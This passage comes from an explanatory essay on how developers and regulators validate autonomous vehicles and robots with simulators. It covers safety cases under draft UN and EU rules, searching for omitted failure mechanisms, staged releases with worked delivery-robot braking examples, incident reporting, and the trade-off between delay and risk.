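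Manufacturers must make a "safety case", an evidence-backed argument that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft global regulation, notes that the draft contains no numerical performance requirements. Authorities judge whether the simulator suits its purpose and may demand demonstrations, audits or more tests. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) confirm that both regulations rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring after release than on tests with fixed pass marks.

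The authority's confirmatory tests may also be virtual. Under a European Commission proposal on how to read the draft, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), such tests are expected to stay within the simulator's scope and capability. This limit is sensible, but a virtual test in the manufacturer's simulator would have the same omissions as the manufacturer's tests.

This flexibility avoids a fixed list of tests that manufacturers could tune their systems to pass, but it leaves a lot to the reviewer's judgement. Experts discussing the use of virtual tests in other vehicle regulations have not yet agreed on what level of credibility to require, how to treat uncertainty, or how large safety margins should be (GlobalAutoRegs).

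### Does any rule require a search for omissions?

None of these rules appears to separately require a search for omitted mechanisms. They require a manufacturer to state the simulator's known limits, which cannot include limits the manufacturer has not discovered.

Some provisions partly address omitted failure modes. The EU regulation requires manufacturers to assess the uncertainty from their modelling assumptions, for example by comparing different modelling approaches where possible. That comparison can expose an omission unless the models share it. Manufacturers must also identify hazards for the safety case, and a thorough analysis could find a mechanism that the simulator lacks.

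Regulators can also list things for manufacturers to consider. Regulation 185 includes a table of animal behaviours as specific as those for pedestrians and cyclists. In May 2026 the organisation Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users. Some experts asked whether vehicles would then have to respond to insects (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026), and the group agreed to discuss the proposal further. The table should make manufacturers less likely to leave deer out of their simulators, but it can only include what the drafters thought of.

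A reviewer could close part of this gap by asking the developer for a record of the search: the hazard analysis they did, the faults they injected, the physical tests they chose for conditions where the simulator might be wrong, and the results of each.

### Releasing a system in stages

Because no review can guarantee that the simulator is complete, developers often limit what a new system may do at first. They could release the delivery robot in the following stages.

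In "shadow mode", the software receives real sensor data and decides what it would do, while a person or an older system stays in charge. Ten camera carts pushed by people, each meeting 100 obstacles a day, would record about one camera dropout a day, and the robot's software would log a late braking command without anyone being hit. Shadow mode can't test the brakes or how pedestrians react to the robot. Similarly, having an agent draft refund decisions for staff to approve doesn't test how customers would respond to the agent's drafts, because they reply to what the staff send.

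The developer then starts with a restrictive setting, releasing ten robots with a limit of 2.8 m/s. They still encounter about one dropout a day, but now stop in 2.94 m, just short of the obstacle. The simulator predicted 1.54 m, so the logs contain clear evidence of an unknown mechanism, again without a collision.

**Results should meet limits stated in advance before the setting is widened.** Suppose the developer will raise the speed limit by 0.3 m/s after 3,000 encounters without a collision. The robots pass this test at 2.8 m/s despite about three dropouts, so the speed limit rises to 3.1 m/s. At the next dropout, a robot hits an obstacle at 1.7 m/s. The rule should also require every stop to be within 0.2 m of its prediction. This would probably catch a dropout during the first 3,000 encounters, which take three days.

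Even the weaker rule makes the collision less severe. At 1.7 m/s, the collision has less than a fifth of the energy it would have at 4.0 m/s, the impact speed under the original 4.1 m/s limit.

**Each changed version should go through the release stages again.** Waymo's school-bus failures appeared after a software update, so a good record with one version is not enough to justify releasing the next one everywhere at once.

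A restrictive setting can also hide a mechanism that matters only at higher speeds, such as skidding on dust. Relaxing the setting in small steps helps because the first skids are then likely to be slight. It helps less with a failure that appears suddenly, like the saturation of Schiaparelli's motion sensor.

Regulators widen limits in a similar way. UN Regulation 157 originally allowed automated lane keeping only up to 60 km/h, and an amendment that took effect in 2023 raised the maximum to 130 km/h. The EU has limited fully automated vehicles to 1,500 registrations a year for each type. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) set out the conditions for lifting that limit for one use, automated parking at no more than 30 km/h.

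The manufacturer must choose the parking system's maximum speed to suit the car park. In physical tests, testers place in the car's path the smallest relevant road user that the system can detect. They do this behind a curve and near the top and bottom of a ramp, among other places. The operating manual must include a process for assessing planned changes to the conditions of use, the kind of change that preceded the Hakuto-R crash.

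### Reporting incidents

Later stages can reveal a problem only if someone records it and reviews the records. According to Sidley, the draft global regulation requires manufacturers to monitor their vehicles, investigate and report safety-relevant events, and update their list of hazards with what they learn. It also requires vehicles to store safety data in a form that investigators can retrieve.

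What developers report affects which of the simulation's omissions are discovered. Reporting only collisions would leave out the robot's 2.94 m stops, but reporting every unusual event would give the regulator too many harmless ones to sort through. In 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, asked to renew its incident reporting requirements for automated vehicles for three years, with less paperwork and more focus on safety-critical information. That may make the reports easier to use, but developers should keep their own fuller records, including every large difference between prediction and outcome.

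### What to do after a surprise

When a robot stops far later than predicted, the developer should first return to a setting with a good record, or stop the robots if there isn't one. The rest of the work is slower:

1. Find the cause, and reproduce it in a physical test if possible.
2. Add the mechanism to the simulator, and measure how often it occurs and how large its effect is.
3. Validate the new version.
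4. Choose the setting again from the full range of alternatives.
5. Recheck every earlier decision that relied on the old simulator.

Adding a mechanism to the simulator can change which alternatives are worth having, so developers who skip the fourth step and only lower the old setting until it passes may miss a better option. For example, a rule to brake whenever images stop arriving makes no difference in the old simulator, but in the new one it can raise the safe speed limit from 2.8 to 3.8 m/s.

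The fifth step is easy to forget. Suppose the developer had also approved a speed limit of 2.8 m/s for a heavier load, which reduces the robot's braking from 4 to 3.5 m/s². The old simulator predicted a stop in 1.68 m, well short of the obstacle. With a dropout, the loaded robot needs 0.7 × 2.8 + 2.8²/(2 × 3.5) = 3.08 m and hits the obstacle. Its limit should be 2.7 m/s, even though 2.8 m/s remains safe for the lighter robot. To find such cases, a developer needs a record of which simulator version supported each decision. This is one reason the EU's documentation requirements are useful.

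### Delay, cost and exposure to unknown faults

Every stage has a drawback. A journey at the speed limit takes 46% longer at 2.8 m/s than at 4.1 m/s. For the camera dropout, three days of slow deliveries are worthwhile, because ten robots at 4.1 m/s would hit about one obstacle a day. But if the dropout occurred in only 1 of every 100,000 encounters, the developer would need about 300 days at the lower limit for a 95% chance of seeing a dropout. At the higher limit, the ten robots would have a collision about every 100 days. Whether preventing those collisions justifies 300 days of slow deliveries depends on how badly a collision could hurt someone.

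Delay can also harm people when the new system is safer than what it replaces. In the insulin study, patients using the controller averaged almost one fewer episode of low blood sugar per night, so years of animal trials would have kept patients on the more dangerous treatment. The study was small and took place in hospital, but it shows why a regulator might accept an imperfect simulator to start human trials sooner.

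NHTSA considers this kind of drawback for vehicles too. Its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) requested comments on how the global rules might affect innovation as well as safety. The motoring federation FIA is more cautious. Its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* describes the rules as a beginning and not as "definitive validation of this technology".

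Restrictive early settings are most justified when the people at risk have not agreed to take part. The patients in the insulin study had consented, and doctors were watching them. A pedestrian who steps in front of a delivery robot has neither protection, and usually gets no benefit from a faster delivery.
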